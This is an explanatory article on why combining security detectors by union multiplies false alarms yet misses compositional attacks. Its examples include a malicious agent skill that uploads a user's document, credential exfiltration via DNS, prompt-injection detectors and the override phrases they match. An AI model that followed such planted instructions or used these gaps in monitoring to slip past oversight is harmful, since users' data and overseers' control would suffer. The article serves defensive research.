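# Why combining security detectors by union raises false alarms and can still miss compositional attacks

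## What is a security detector, and how can several be combined?

A security detector is a rule or model that examines an item, such as a file, message, command or system log line, and flags it if it looks malicious. Virus scanners, spam filters and the intrusion detection systems that watch company networks are all detectors. Signature detectors search for descriptions of known attacks, so they do badly on attacks that nobody has described yet. Anomaly detectors learn what normal behaviour looks like and report departures from it. They can detect new attacks, but they also report a lot of harmless but unusual behaviour.

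Because the two methods fail in different ways, researchers have long proposed combining them. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, traces the idea to proposals from 1988. The simplest combination is to run several detectors side by side and raise an alarm when any one of them fires. This is appealing because the group catches everything that any single detector catches. But Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, a benchmark of malicious add-ons for AI agents, argue that this rule accumulates false alarms and still cannot detect an attack that lies in the relationship between an add-on's parts.

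### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most detectors compute a score, a number that is higher for more suspicious items. An operator sets a threshold, and the detector flags every item whose score reaches it. This yes-or-no result is the verdict. Simple rules produce a verdict without a score.

Choosing a threshold means trading missed attacks against false alarms. The table shows an invented detector's results on 100 attacks and 10,000 benign items at three thresholds.

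| Threshold | Attacks flagged (of 100) | Benign items flagged (of 10,000) | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 20 | 60% | 0.2% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 200 | 90% | 2% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 98 | 2,000 | 98% | 20% | 5% |

The true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of attacks that the detector flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign items that it flags. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks. At a threshold of 0.5, 90 of the detector's 290 alarms are real, so its precision is 31%. The base rate is the share of all items that are attacks, here 100 out of 10,100, or about 1%.

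TPR is computed only from attacks and FPR only from benign items, so neither changes with the mix of the two, but precision does. If the same detector, at the same threshold, receives only one attack for every 10,000 benign items, it will raise on average 0.9 real alarms for every 200 false ones. Its precision falls below half a percent, although the detector is no worse than before.

Real base rates are often lower still. Axelsson considered a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching about ten records, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an attack. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need an FPR of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson assumed these figures, but they are plausible for such a site. He worried mainly that the person who answers the alarms would learn to ignore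 a system that is usually wrong.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR at every possible threshold. Each row of the table is one point on it. A detector that guesses at random flags attacks and benign items at equal rates, so its curve is the diagonal, while a useful detector's curve bends towards the top left corner. The area under the curve, AUROC, is the chance that the detector scores a random attack above a random benign item, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. AUROC covers every threshold, including those no team would tolerate, so a detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the very low FPRs that Axelsson's example requires.

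All of these rates depend on what counts as one item. Axelsson counted log records. A monitor of AI systems might score each message, or wait and score the whole session. If a session contains hundreds of messages, an FPR of 1% per message produces far more false alarms than an FPR of 1% per session.

### AI agents and where to watch them

An AI agent is a language model that writes text and also acts through tools, which let it read files, run commands or send messages. The model uses a tool by issuing a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and its arguments. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term harness for the software around the model that assembles its input, dispatches its tool calls and handles requests for approval.

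A skill is a package that extends an agent, and anyone can publish one. The open standard Agent Skills, whose format Anthropic originally developed, describes a skill as a folder with a file of written instructions and, optionally, scripts and other resources. At startup the agent loads only each skill's name and description. When a task matches the description, the agent reads the full instructions and follows them, running the scripts where needed.

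In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads, in order to redirect it. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve the candidate. This can work because a language model receives its instructions and the content it reads as one stream of text, with no enforced boundary between them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list web pages, emails, code repositories and tool results among the places where attackers can plant instructions.

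A defender can collect evidence of such attacks at several places in a system, called layers. Before anything runs, a scanner can inspect a skill's instructions and code, or the descriptions that tell the model what each tool does. During a run, a monitor can read the prompt, the messages, the tool calls and their results. At the operating system layer, a defender can observe system calls, the requests a program makes to open a file or a network connection. The model's internal activations are another layer. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a design in which small classifiers read those activations just before the agent acts, and the system then allows the action, sends it for review or blocks it.

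A detector's view is the part of the evidence it can read. A view is limited by its layer, such as the conversation or the system calls, and by its span, which is how much of the session it covers. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a tampered tool that does the job the user asked for while also reading stored credentials and sending them to an attacker. The conversation looks normal, but both the reading and the sending appear in the system calls. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) separates rules that can be checked on the current tool call alone from rules that need the history, such as a check on where a payee's details came from. Two detectors can therefore watch the same layer and still have different views, if one reads single messages and the other reads the whole session.

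### Rules for combining detectors

Suppose three detectors examine one skill. Detector A reads the instructions and gives a score of 0.9. Detector B reads the code and gives 0.4. Detector C reads the system calls from a trial run and gives 0.1. If each has a threshold of 0.5, A's verdict is malicious, while B's and C's are benign.

A union, or OR rule, raises an alarm when at least one detector fires, so it raises one here. An intersection, or AND rule, requires all three to fire, and a majority vote requires at least two, so neither raises an alarm. The three rules differ only in how many malicious verdicts they require, and requiring more reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. The union raises a false alarm if A is wrong about this skill, while the majority vote misses an attack if A is right. Teams can also mix the rules. They might treat A as the main detector and require B or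 C to confirm its alarms, which would also let this skill pass.

A cascade runs the detectors in order. Each one settles the cases where its score is decisive and passes the rest on. Suppose a score of 0.8 or more raises an alarm immediately, a score of 0.2 or less clears the item immediately, and anything in between goes to the next detector. If A runs first, the skill triggers an alarm and B and C never run. If C runs first, the skill is cleared and A never runs. Unlike in a vote, then, the order of the detectors can change the result. People usually accept this because a detector that uses few resources can settle most items and leave only the doubtful ones to a detector that uses more. A cascade gives the same answers as a union if its early stages can raise alarms but never clear an item, and the same answers as an intersection if they can clear items but never raise an alarm.

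Fusion combines the evidence from several views before any of it is turned into a final verdict. A shallow form combines the scores. The plain average of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 is 0.47, just under the threshold, so there is no alarm. If the team trusts A more and counts its score twice, the average rises to 0.58, which triggers an alarm. A deeper form combines the evidence behind the scores. King and colleagues compute 29 numbers from a session's prompt, tool descriptions and tool calls, and another 57 from its system calls, then feed all 86 to one detector. Such a detector can learn that a particular request and a particular network connection are suspicious together even if each is ordinary alone.

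In this deeper form, the fused detector works from the underlying evidence, so the scores 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 do not determine its result. It may find something that A, B and C each had no way to score. A rule over verdicts has much less information, so it must treat all items with the same three verdicts alike. When all three verdicts are benign, neither the union, the intersection nor the majority vote raises an alarm.

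### Attacks made of ordinary parts

A compositional attack is one whose harm arises from how several parts combine, while each part can look legitimate alone. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, describe a skill for making and editing PowerPoint presentations. Its written instructions take the agent through the editing, have it pack the result into a finished file, and then require it to run a "backup" script on that file. The script opens whatever file it receives and uploads it to an outside server. (The server's address contains the name of SkillJect, a research method for generating such attacks, so this one may be a demonstration. It works the same way regardless.)

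Someone who reads only the instructions finds a routine job that ends with a routine backup. The script on its own is a short program that uploads a file, and whether that is harmful depends on what the file contains and whether the user wanted it sent. Reading both reveals the theft, because the instructions prepare the user's document and the script sends it to an outside server. A code scanner could catch this skill by flagging every script that sends data to an outside server, but it would also flag every legitimate skill that needs to upload files.

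Guo and colleagues use the term "mixed attack" for this pattern, in which the instructions prepare something that a script then uses. The parts of an attack can also be actions spread over time. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent follows a maintenance guide that tells it to read a value from a local file and copy it into a DNS record, part of the public directory that matches internet names to addresses. Both actions are routine, but the value is a secret credential, and whoever controls the domain can now read it.

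*When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives a strict version of the idea. Let the parts be x₁ to x_K, let v(xᵢ) be what a detector can read of part i, and let C(x₁, …, x_K) be the object that the parts form when assembled. Let h be 1 for something harmful and 0 for something benign. An attack is locally benign for the view v if h(v(xᵢ)) = 0 for every part while h(C(x₁, …, x_K)) = 1. The definition depends on the view, so the same attack can be locally benign for one detector and easily caught by another. Many compositional attacks don't meet this definition because they leave a suspicious word or address in one of their parts, where an ordinary detector may well find it.

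### Two propositions

The complaint against unions contains two propositions:

1. A union of detectors raises more false alarms than its members do individually.
2. A union of detectors does not catch compositional attacks.

Counting flagged benign items can settle the claim that a union raises false alarms. A union flags every benign item that any member flags, so it has at least as many false alarms as its noisiest member. How many more it has depends on how much the members' false alarms overlap. The claim that a union can still miss compositional attacks is about what its members can read, so false alarm counts are not evidence for or against it.

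The two claims therefore need separate arguments, because either can hold without the other. If three detectors each read one part of a skill and never flag a benign item, their union raises no false alarms, but it may still miss the presentation skill. If a fourth detector reads the instructions and the script together and recognises the theft, adding it lets the union catch the skill, however many false alarms the other detectors raise.

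The proposition about compositional attacks is too strong if taken literally. It could be true only for unions in which each detector examines just part of the attack. Even then, "catch" has to mean more than raising an alarm, since a detector that flags every item will also flag every compositional attack. The fair test is whether the union flags such attacks more often than it flags benign items whose parts look the same.

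## How many false alarms does a union of detectors add?

Suppose detectors A and B each flag 100 of 10,000 benign items, so each has an FPR of 1%. Their union flags every item that either detector flags, which is 200 minus the number flagged by both. That total ranges from 100, if A and B flag the same items and the union has the same FPR as either detector alone, to 200, if they have no flagged items in common.

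By the same reasoning, a union of any number of detectors has an FPR of at least the largest FPR among its members and at most the sum of their FPRs. These limits hold no matter how the detectors' mistakes are related.

A single figure requires an assumption about the overlap. The usual one is independence, which means that if one detector flags a benign item, the chance that another flags it stays the same. The item then escapes only if every detector passes it, and the chances multiply:

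union FPR = 1 − (1 − FPR₁)(1 − FPR₂)…(1 − FPRₙ)

If false alarms are independent, the union of five detectors with a 1% false-alarm rate each has a rate of 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, slightly less than the 5% sum of the individual rates. For ten detectors at 2% each, the union's rate is 18.3%, compared with a sum of 20%.

At low error rates, detectors that err independently are close to the worst case, in which they share no false alarms. If A and B each falsely flag 100 of 10,000 benign items and err independently, they share one false alarm on average, so their union flags about 199. The union's count falls well below the sum of 200 only if the detectors make the same mistakes far more often than they would by chance.

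Some detectors share false alarms, which reduces the union's total, but by less than one might expect. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set the thresholds of seven monitors so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 benign prompts. One pair together flagged 1.8%, which implies about 20 shared false alarms. If the two monitors were independent, they would be expected to share only one, yet even with this overlap the union had 90% as many false alarms as the two monitors' counts added together.

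Detectors tend to raise false alarms on different items because they react to different things. A code scanner may flag a legitimate backup script because it uploads files, while a text detector may flag stern installation instructions because they read like an attempt to give orders. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026), which maps the errors of several prompt-injection detectors sample by sample, describes them as "concentrated but not identical across detectors". One detector raised false alarms across dense groups of benign samples, while others mostly missed attacks. Teams combine detectors because of these differences, since a second copy of the same detector would add neither detections nor false alarms.

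### Checking many times

A single detector that checks repeatedly accumulates false alarms in the same way. If a monitor has an FPR of 1% per check and makes 50 independent checks in a session, it flags 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%, of benign sessions at least once. Five such monitors make 250 checks, and if all of these are independent, their union flags 92% of benign sessions.

Independence is less plausible across the steps of a session than across detectors, because the steps resemble each other. A monitor that flags an unusual file name once will probably flag it again. The monitor could flag as few as 1% of benign sessions if all its false alarms fell in the same few sessions, and it would flag 50% if no session had more than one. The true figure depends on how much the alarms cluster, so a team can find it only by measuring whole sessions.

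Even a good detector's false alarms add up over many checks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks the actions of the company's coding agent. It had a false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls. If false alarms were independent across actions, about a third of benign sessions with 100 checked actions would have at least one.

### A test on web agents

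*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest published test of a union of detectors against its own members. It covers prompt injection against web agents, which browse sites, click buttons and fill in forms for a user. The benchmark draws on six published attacks and contains 991 malicious and 2,707 benign pieces of text, and 2,022 malicious and 948 benign images. The benign text comes from the same kinds of source as the malicious text: comments, emails and messages, image captions, and web page text.

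Five detectors read the text. Known-answer detection asks a language model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text, and treats failure as a sign that the text took control. DataSentinel is a version of this trained against a simulated attacker. PromptArmor asks GPT-4o whether the text contains a malicious instruction. PromptGuard is a small model trained to classify text, and Embedding-T is a simple classifier that uses a numerical summary of the text. The five image detectors are two models asked directly for a verdict, a third model trained to give one, a classifier that uses numerical summaries, and JailGuard, which alters an image several times and checks whether a model's descriptions of the versions differ.

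Liu and colleagues combined each group of five by union and by majority vote.

| Detector | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Text** | | |
| Known-answer detection | 0.00% | 0.11% |
| PromptArmor | 27.65% | 0.11% |
| Embedding-T | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| PromptGuard | 9.28% | 0.41% |
| DataSentinel | 18.16% | 1.08% |
| Union of the five | 30.78% | 1.70% |
| Majority vote | 5.85% | 0.00% |
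| **Images** | | |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 38.13% | 0.21% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, prompted | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| JailGuard | 6.78% | 4.54% |
| Embedding-I | 2.87% | 0.32% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, fine-tuned | 20.82% | 9.28% |
| Union of the five | 49.75% | 13.82% |
| Majority vote | 1.24% | 0.00% |

For text, the five detectors' FPRs add up to 1.71%, and the union's FPR is 1.70%. The published rates correspond to about 46 false alarms in both cases, so apparently no two detectors flagged the same benign text. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that different detectors flag different benign items. That is true of their data, but with so few false alarms, almost no overlap would be expected from independent detectors too. The image detectors made enough mistakes to show the difference between independence and no overlap. Their FPRs add up to 14.35%, which would be the union's rate if no two detectors flagged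 the same benign image. The formula for independence gives 13.86%, and the union's measured rate was 13.82%.

The gain in detection was much smaller for text than for images. PromptArmor alone caught 274 of the 991 malicious texts, with 3 false alarms, while the union caught 305, with 46 false alarms. For images, the union caught half the attacks and the best single detector caught 38%, but the union's FPR was more than 60 times as high. The majority vote eliminated false alarms for both text and images, but it also missed nearly all attacks, because three of the five detectors rarely flagged the same input.

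Each text detector missed most attacks that contain no explicit instruction, such as a caption that states a false price or a label that marks a spot as the right place for the agent to enter an address. The union caught 17 of 390 such texts, and all 17 were captions. It also caught only 3 of 216 malicious pop-ups, which do contain an instruction but surround it with ordinary page text. When Liu and colleagues rewrote one set of attacks to remove the explicit commands, PromptArmor's detection rate fell by about half.

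These detection rates mean little without the matching FPR. The image union flagged 12.8% of the screenshots from WebInject, an attack that makes invisible changes to a page's pixels, but it also flagged 16.8% of benign screenshots. An alarm from this union is therefore no evidence of a WebInject attack, even though the results table lists the 12.8% as detections.

Liu and colleagues describe the union's extra false alarms as slight, which is true for a single piece of text, but a page contains many pieces. Their data averaged 6.7 comments per page, and the union's false positive rate was 2.48% per comment, so they estimate that the union would flag 15.5% of benign pages. This estimate assumes independence, but the true figure can't be much higher, because about 20 flagged comments spread over 120 pages could affect at most about 20 pages, or 16.7%.

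### When attacks are rare

Whether a given FPR is tolerable depends on how many of the alarms are real. With p for the base rate, Bayes' theorem gives:

precision = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

The next table compares a single detector with a union of five on a hypothetical set of one million items, 100 of which are attacks. The union catches nearly all of the attacks.

| | One detector | Union of five |
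|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 90% | 99% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 4.9% |
| Real alarms | 90 | 99 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 48,995 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The four added detectors find nine more attacks and raise about 39,000 more false alarms, or more than 4,000 for each additional attack. That may be worthwhile if each attack could destroy the company and each alarm takes a second to dismiss, but it would not be for most security teams.

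The imbalance arises because TPR cannot exceed 100%. If a detector already catches 90% of attacks, adding others can raise the TPR by a factor of at most 1.11, but it can raise the FPR fivefold or more. Axelsson likewise showed that in intrusion detection, changes in the FPR affect precision far more than changes in the TPR. In his example, catching only 70% of intrusions instead of all of them, at the same FPR, lowers precision from two thirds to 58%.

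Weak detectors are an exception. Suppose five detectors each catch 10% of attacks, all different ones, at an FPR of 1%. Their union catches 50% at an FPR of about 5%, so its precision is about the same as theirs. A union lowers precision only when the FPR grows by a larger factor than the TPR does. In the web-agent test it did. With one attack in 10,000 pieces of text, the published rates imply a precision of about 2.5% for PromptArmor alone and 0.2% for the text union. (PromptArmor's figure rests on only three false alarms, so it could easily be off by a factor of two.)

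### What happens to the alarms

Many organisations send alarms to a security operations centre, where analysts decide which ones to investigate. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues examined 115 million alerts that a network monitoring tool raised at one nine-person centre between 2018 and 2022. The daily total ranged from 24,000 to 134,000. About 0.01% of the alerts were associated with successful attacks, and at least 27% came from failed attacks. Almost half correctly matched a rule but had an innocent explanation, such as an outdated program that the organisation had chosen to keep. Despite this volume, 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period were not detectable from the network alerts.

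Security researchers use the term alert fatigue when analysts face so many false alerts that they miss real attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, still lists Axelsson's base-rate problem as one of the main causes of alert fatigue. But the experimental evidence is less clear-cut than the term suggests. Axelsson relied on studies of power stations and paper mills because nobody had tested how people handle intrusion alarms.

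*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reports such a test with 51 participants, recruited through a university. Each judged 50 simulated alarms about suspicious logins. In one group half the alarms were false, and in the other 86% were. The second group took 40% longer, and a median of 33% of the alarms its members escalated were real, against 80% in the first group. But they did not miss significantly more real attacks. However, the sessions lasted only about an hour, and 86% is low compared with the rate at the centre that Yang and colleagues studied.

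A larger test found a much worse effect over long sessions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes 1,053 paid testers who worked with a coding agent that asked permission for its actions. Once per session, the experimenters replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published the result to support replacing the permission requests with a classifier. The requests were not detector alarms, but they resemble the output of a very noisy union because almost all of them are harmless. Outside the experiment, users approved 97% of such requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off.

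Teams also respond by weakening the detectors. When a rule raises too many false alarms, an analyst typically adds an exclusion, which stops the rule from firing in a particular circumstance. Dhananjeyan and U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, traced this through nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 87% were still in force three years later. Many exclusions name a file or folder, and an attacker with no special privileges could satisfy 64% of those by choosing the right file name. A union that starts with high recall and low precision may therefore lose some recall as teams add exclusions to reduce its false alarms.

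When software acts on alarms without a person, each false alarm may stop legitimate work. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guardrails, which are detectors that block harmful instructions to agents acting in a physical or simulated environment. An agent completed 61.9% of its safe tasks without a guardrail, and 45.2% with one that flagged 26.8% of benign cases at the planning stage. When the same guardrail also received a camera image, its FPR fell to 18.1% and completion rose to 50.7%.

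The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds to it. In Anthropic's coding agent, a blocked action returns to the agent with a reason, and the agent usually finds another way to proceed. The system involves the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic says this makes an FPR of 0.4% tolerable in long tasks. The same rate would be a serious problem if every false alarm ended the session.

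Another way to protect analysts is to rank the alarms, so that they start with the most suspicious and stop when time runs out. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, ranked alarms by signs such as their rarity and how many different rules had fired on the same machine. Across eight datasets, this ranking had an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for ranking by the severity level that each rule's author had assigned. A plain union discards this information, because it raises the same alarm whether one detector fires or five do.

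Ranking alarms by a monitor's own score may not be enough to filter out the false ones. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that between 39% and 58% of the alarms from monitors of AI agents concerned safe behaviour. True and false alarms had similar scores, so no cutoff separated them cleanly. The share of false alarms is likely to be higher in deployment, because unsafe behaviour is presumably much less common in ordinary use than in the benchmark runs the paper studied.

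### Sharing a false-alarm budget

A team can limit a union's false alarms by raising each detector's threshold. To keep a union of five detectors within an FPR of 1%, the team can hold each one to 0.2%. A union's FPR never exceeds the sum of its members' rates, so the total is at most 1%, however much their false alarms overlap. This is the Bonferroni correction. If the detectors are independent, the Šidák correction allows each one 1 − 0.99^(1/5), or about 0.201%, which is barely higher.

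Where false alarms overlap, both corrections are stricter than necessary. The team can instead run the whole union on a sample of benign items and adjust the thresholds until the union flags 1% of them. The same approach works for repeated checks. *E-valuator* (2025) records each successful session's highest score across all steps and sets the threshold so that only the permitted share of these scores exceeds it. The limit then applies to whole sessions of any length, and the steps need not be independent.

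A union can avoid raising more false alarms than a single detector if the team raises the thresholds as it adds detectors, but this is not always possible. PromptArmor, for example, gives only a yes or a no, so it has no threshold to raise. Very small false alarm budgets are also hard to verify. Five detectors that each make 50 checks per session have 250 chances to raise a false alarm, so a Bonferroni limit of 1% per session allows each check a rate of only 0.004%. At that rate, a sample of 10,000 benign checks would contain 0.4 false alarms on average, too few to set a threshold by. A threshold that works on the sample may also fail on other traffic. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested an alarm that detects changes in a classifier's scores and found that, without recalibration, its false alarm rate was 5.4 times as high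 on mixed traffic.

The main drawback of lowering the false alarm rate is that detectors miss more attacks. *CURA* (2026) describes the same trade-off in alarms that warn when an agent using a computer is about to fail at its task. The alarms caught 56% of failures on average when the permitted false alarm rate was 20% per session, 41% when it was 10%, and 24% when it was 5%. Anthropic's classifier reduces false alarms by adding a second stage of review instead of raising the threshold. Its first stage blocked 8.5% of benign actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones in a small set of real cases. A more careful second stage reviewed everything the first had flagged, which cut the false positive rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%.

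How many attacks a union catches depends on whether the tightened detectors still catch different attacks. The invented detector from the previous section catches 60% of attacks at an FPR of 0.2% and 90% at 2%. Five detectors with those rates, each held to 0.2%, would together catch 99% of attacks if their misses were independent. If they all missed the same attacks, they would catch 60%, and the team would do better to run one of them with the whole 1% FPR budget.

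Karne's monitors were closer to the second case. He tested them on 344 harmful requests that a language model refuses when the wording is blunt but answers when it is softer. The best single monitor, at an FPR of 1%, missed 153 of the softer versions. Adding a second monitor, also set to an FPR of 1%, reduced the misses to 108 but raised the combined FPR to 1.8%. The best monitor alone, with its threshold loosened to give the same 1.8% FPR, missed 116. The second monitor therefore accounted for only 8 of the 45 extra catches, and the rest came from accepting more false alarms.

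When Karne limited each pair of monitors to a joint false positive rate of 1%, none of the 21 unions beat the best single monitor. At the same limit, all seven monitors together missed 184 requests. Averaging two monitors' scores instead of taking their union, again at 1%, beat the best single monitor for only one of the 21 pairs, which missed 133 requests.

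## When does another detector catch more attacks?

Combining Karne's monitors barely improved detection at a fixed false positive rate, but other detectors complement each other better. A second detector is useful if it flags attacks that the first one misses without raising too many false alarms. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how rare attacks are and how much harm a missed one does.

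### The price of an extra detection

Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give the expected cost of a detector's mistakes, per item, as:

base rate × (1 − TPR) × cost of a miss + (1 − base rate) × FPR × cost of a false alarm

Adding a detector to a union raises the TPR by some amount (the added TPR) and the FPR by some amount (the added FPR). The added TPR saves base rate × added TPR × cost of a miss. The added FPR costs (1 − base rate) × added FPR × cost of a false alarm. The detector is worth adding if it saves more than it costs, which rearranges to:

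cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm > ((1 − base rate) / base rate) × (added FPR / added TPR)

The right-hand side is the number of extra false alarms for each extra attack caught. In the previous section's invented example, a missed attack would have to be more than about 4,300 times as bad as a false alarm to justify the four added detectors.

The condition leaves out the resources needed to run the detector, which are trivial for a text pattern but can matter for a language model. It depends on the added rates, which can differ greatly from the detector's own rates. For example, a detector that catches 90% of attacks has an added TPR of zero if the union already catches them. A team therefore has to test the new detector and the existing ones on the same items.

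A second detector can be worth adding even if it catches fewer attacks and raises more false alarms than the existing one. In *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Ulvila and Gaffney (2003) analysed two detectors with error rates similar to those of real systems in a 1998 evaluation. The better one caught 72% of intrusions at an FPR of 0.015%, and the weaker one caught 50% at 0.06%. The evaluation had 43 intrusions in 660,000 network sessions, and they assumed that a miss cost 500 times as much as a false alarm. If the detectors err independently, their union catches 86% of intrusions at an FPR of 0.075%, and the expected cost is about 40% lower than with the better detector alone. By the condition above, the weaker detector would be worth adding as long as a miss cost more than about 66 times as much as a false alarm.

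The same analysis favours other rules when intrusions are rarer. Below about one intrusion in 5.7 million sessions, it is best to respond only if both detectors fire. Between that rate and about one in 270,000, it is best to follow the better detector and ignore the weaker one. Only above that is the union best. (In general, the right response to a combination of verdicts depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often attacks produce it than benign items do.)

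Ulvila and Gaffney conclude that two detectors are better than one unless one of them is worthless. This is the strongest case for unions, but it relies on their untested assumption that the detectors are independent. In their example, the better detector was already at its most sensitive setting, so it could not be adjusted to catch more intrusions.

### The Sentinel Agents experiment

Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, measured what extra detectors add when the main one is a language model. Their Sentinel reads the messages that AI agents post to a shared conversation, in this case about planning a trip. It has three components and raises an alarm if any of them fires:

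- The rules are four text patterns. They look for "ignore" or a similar word shortly before "instruction", "rule" or "previous", for phrases such as "developer mode", for words such as "password" or "token", and for the names of sensitive files.
- The behavioural check compares a message with the sender's earlier ones. It flags bursts of messages, repeated wording and sudden changes in length, and usually abstains if the sender has little history.
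- A language model scores each message from 0 to 1 on five kinds of risk. It flags a prompt injection score of at least 0.7, or a score of at least 0.5 for any other risk.

Gosmar and Dahl tried two language models that run on a laptop, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3 8B. A third model generated the test set of 500 attacks and 500 benign messages. The attacks included 200 prompt injections, 200 attempts to extract data, misuse tools or assume a false identity, and 100 messages that were false, unsupported or likely to induce fabrication. Many of the benign messages were deliberately difficult, such as quoted attacks and authorised data exports.

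| Detectors | Attacks flagged (of 500) | Benign messages flagged (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 130 | 50 |
| Behavioural check | 28 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 | 419 | 57 |
| Union of all three, with Gemma 4 | 419 | 84 |
| Qwen3 | 217 | 11 |
| Union of all three, with Qwen3 | 276 | 58 |

With Gemma 4, the rules added no detections and 27 false alarms. They caught only attacks that Gosmar and Dahl had classed as easy, and Gemma 4 caught every easy attack by itself. Gemma 4 also caught every attack that the behavioural check caught. The added TPR was therefore zero, so adding the rules would not be justified, however harmful a missed attack might be.

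Qwen3 missed 150 of the 200 prompt injections, leaving much more for the other components to find. They added 59 detections, 58 of them prompt injections, and 47 false alarms. If one message in 1,000 is an attack, the condition gives 999 × 47/59, so a miss must be about 800 times as harmful as a false alarm for the union to be worthwhile. That is plausible if an attack could leak a customer database, but less so if the worst outcome is a wrong hotel booking. At the same attack rate, a miss would have to be about 500 times as harmful as a false alarm to justify the text union in the web-agent test of Liu and colleagues.

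Gosmar and Dahl report an improvement with Qwen3 because the union raised the F1 score from 0.60 to 0.66. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it depends on the share of messages that are attacks, which was half in their data. If one message in 1,000 were an attack and the error rates stayed the same, the union would lower precision from about 1.9% to 0.5%, and F1 would fall too.

The published counts also show what each of the two added components contributed. The rules brought 31 of the extra detections and all 47 false alarms, so adding them alone would be worthwhile only at a cost ratio of about 1,500 or more. The behavioural check brought the other 28 detections and no false alarms, so it is worth adding at almost any ratio.

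However, this test gave the behavioural check few chances to raise a false alarm, because nearly every conversation had only one message. Gosmar and Dahl also ran the rules and the check, without a language model, on 100 conversations of 7 to 12 messages, half of them adversarial. The rules caught 23 of the 50 adversarial conversations and flagged no benign ones. The check caught 40 but also flagged 25 of the 50 benign ones, all of which contained legitimate repeated questions. The check does not analyse what messages mean, so it cannot distinguish a user who repeats a question from an attacker who keeps probing.

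The union caught all 50 adversarial conversations. The rules caught ten that the check missed, in which the attacker switched between senders, and added no false alarms. The check caught 27 that the rules missed, but it also flagged half of the benign conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, adding the check would be worthwhile only if missing an attack were at least about 900 times as bad as raising a false alarm. The ratio is probably lower in ordinary traffic, where legitimate repetition is presumably less common than in this test.

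The main test also put the rules at a disadvantage. The tool-abuse attacks avoided the phrases that the rules match, while many benign messages were written to include them. The rules might add fewer false alarms on natural traffic.

### OR, AND, majority vote and cascade

Doctors combine medical tests in similar ways. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls the OR rule "believe the positive" and the AND rule "believe the negative". In "believe the extreme", which resembles a cascade, only people with an unclear first result take the second test.

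Gosmar and Dahl applied four combination rules to the same stored results, so any differences in outcome come only from the combination rule. Their AND rule combines the rule-based detector with the language model and leaves out the behavioural check.

| Combination | Gemma 4: attacks flagged | Gemma 4: benign flagged | Qwen3: attacks flagged | Qwen3: benign flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 419 | 57 | 217 | 11 |
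| OR | 419 | 84 | 276 | 58 |
| AND | 130 | 23 | 99 | 3 |
| Majority vote | 158 | 23 | 99 | 3 |
| Cascade | 419 | 57 | 232 | 23 |

The AND rule can't catch more attacks than its weakest detector, and the text rules caught only 130. Gemma 4 also caught all 130 of those, and Qwen3 caught 99 of them. AND could still be the right choice where false alarms do a lot of harm. Qwen3 alone caught 118 more attacks than Qwen3 and the text rules combined by AND, and raised eight more false alarms. If one message in 1,000 is an attack, AND is therefore better when a miss is less than about 68 times as bad as a false alarm.

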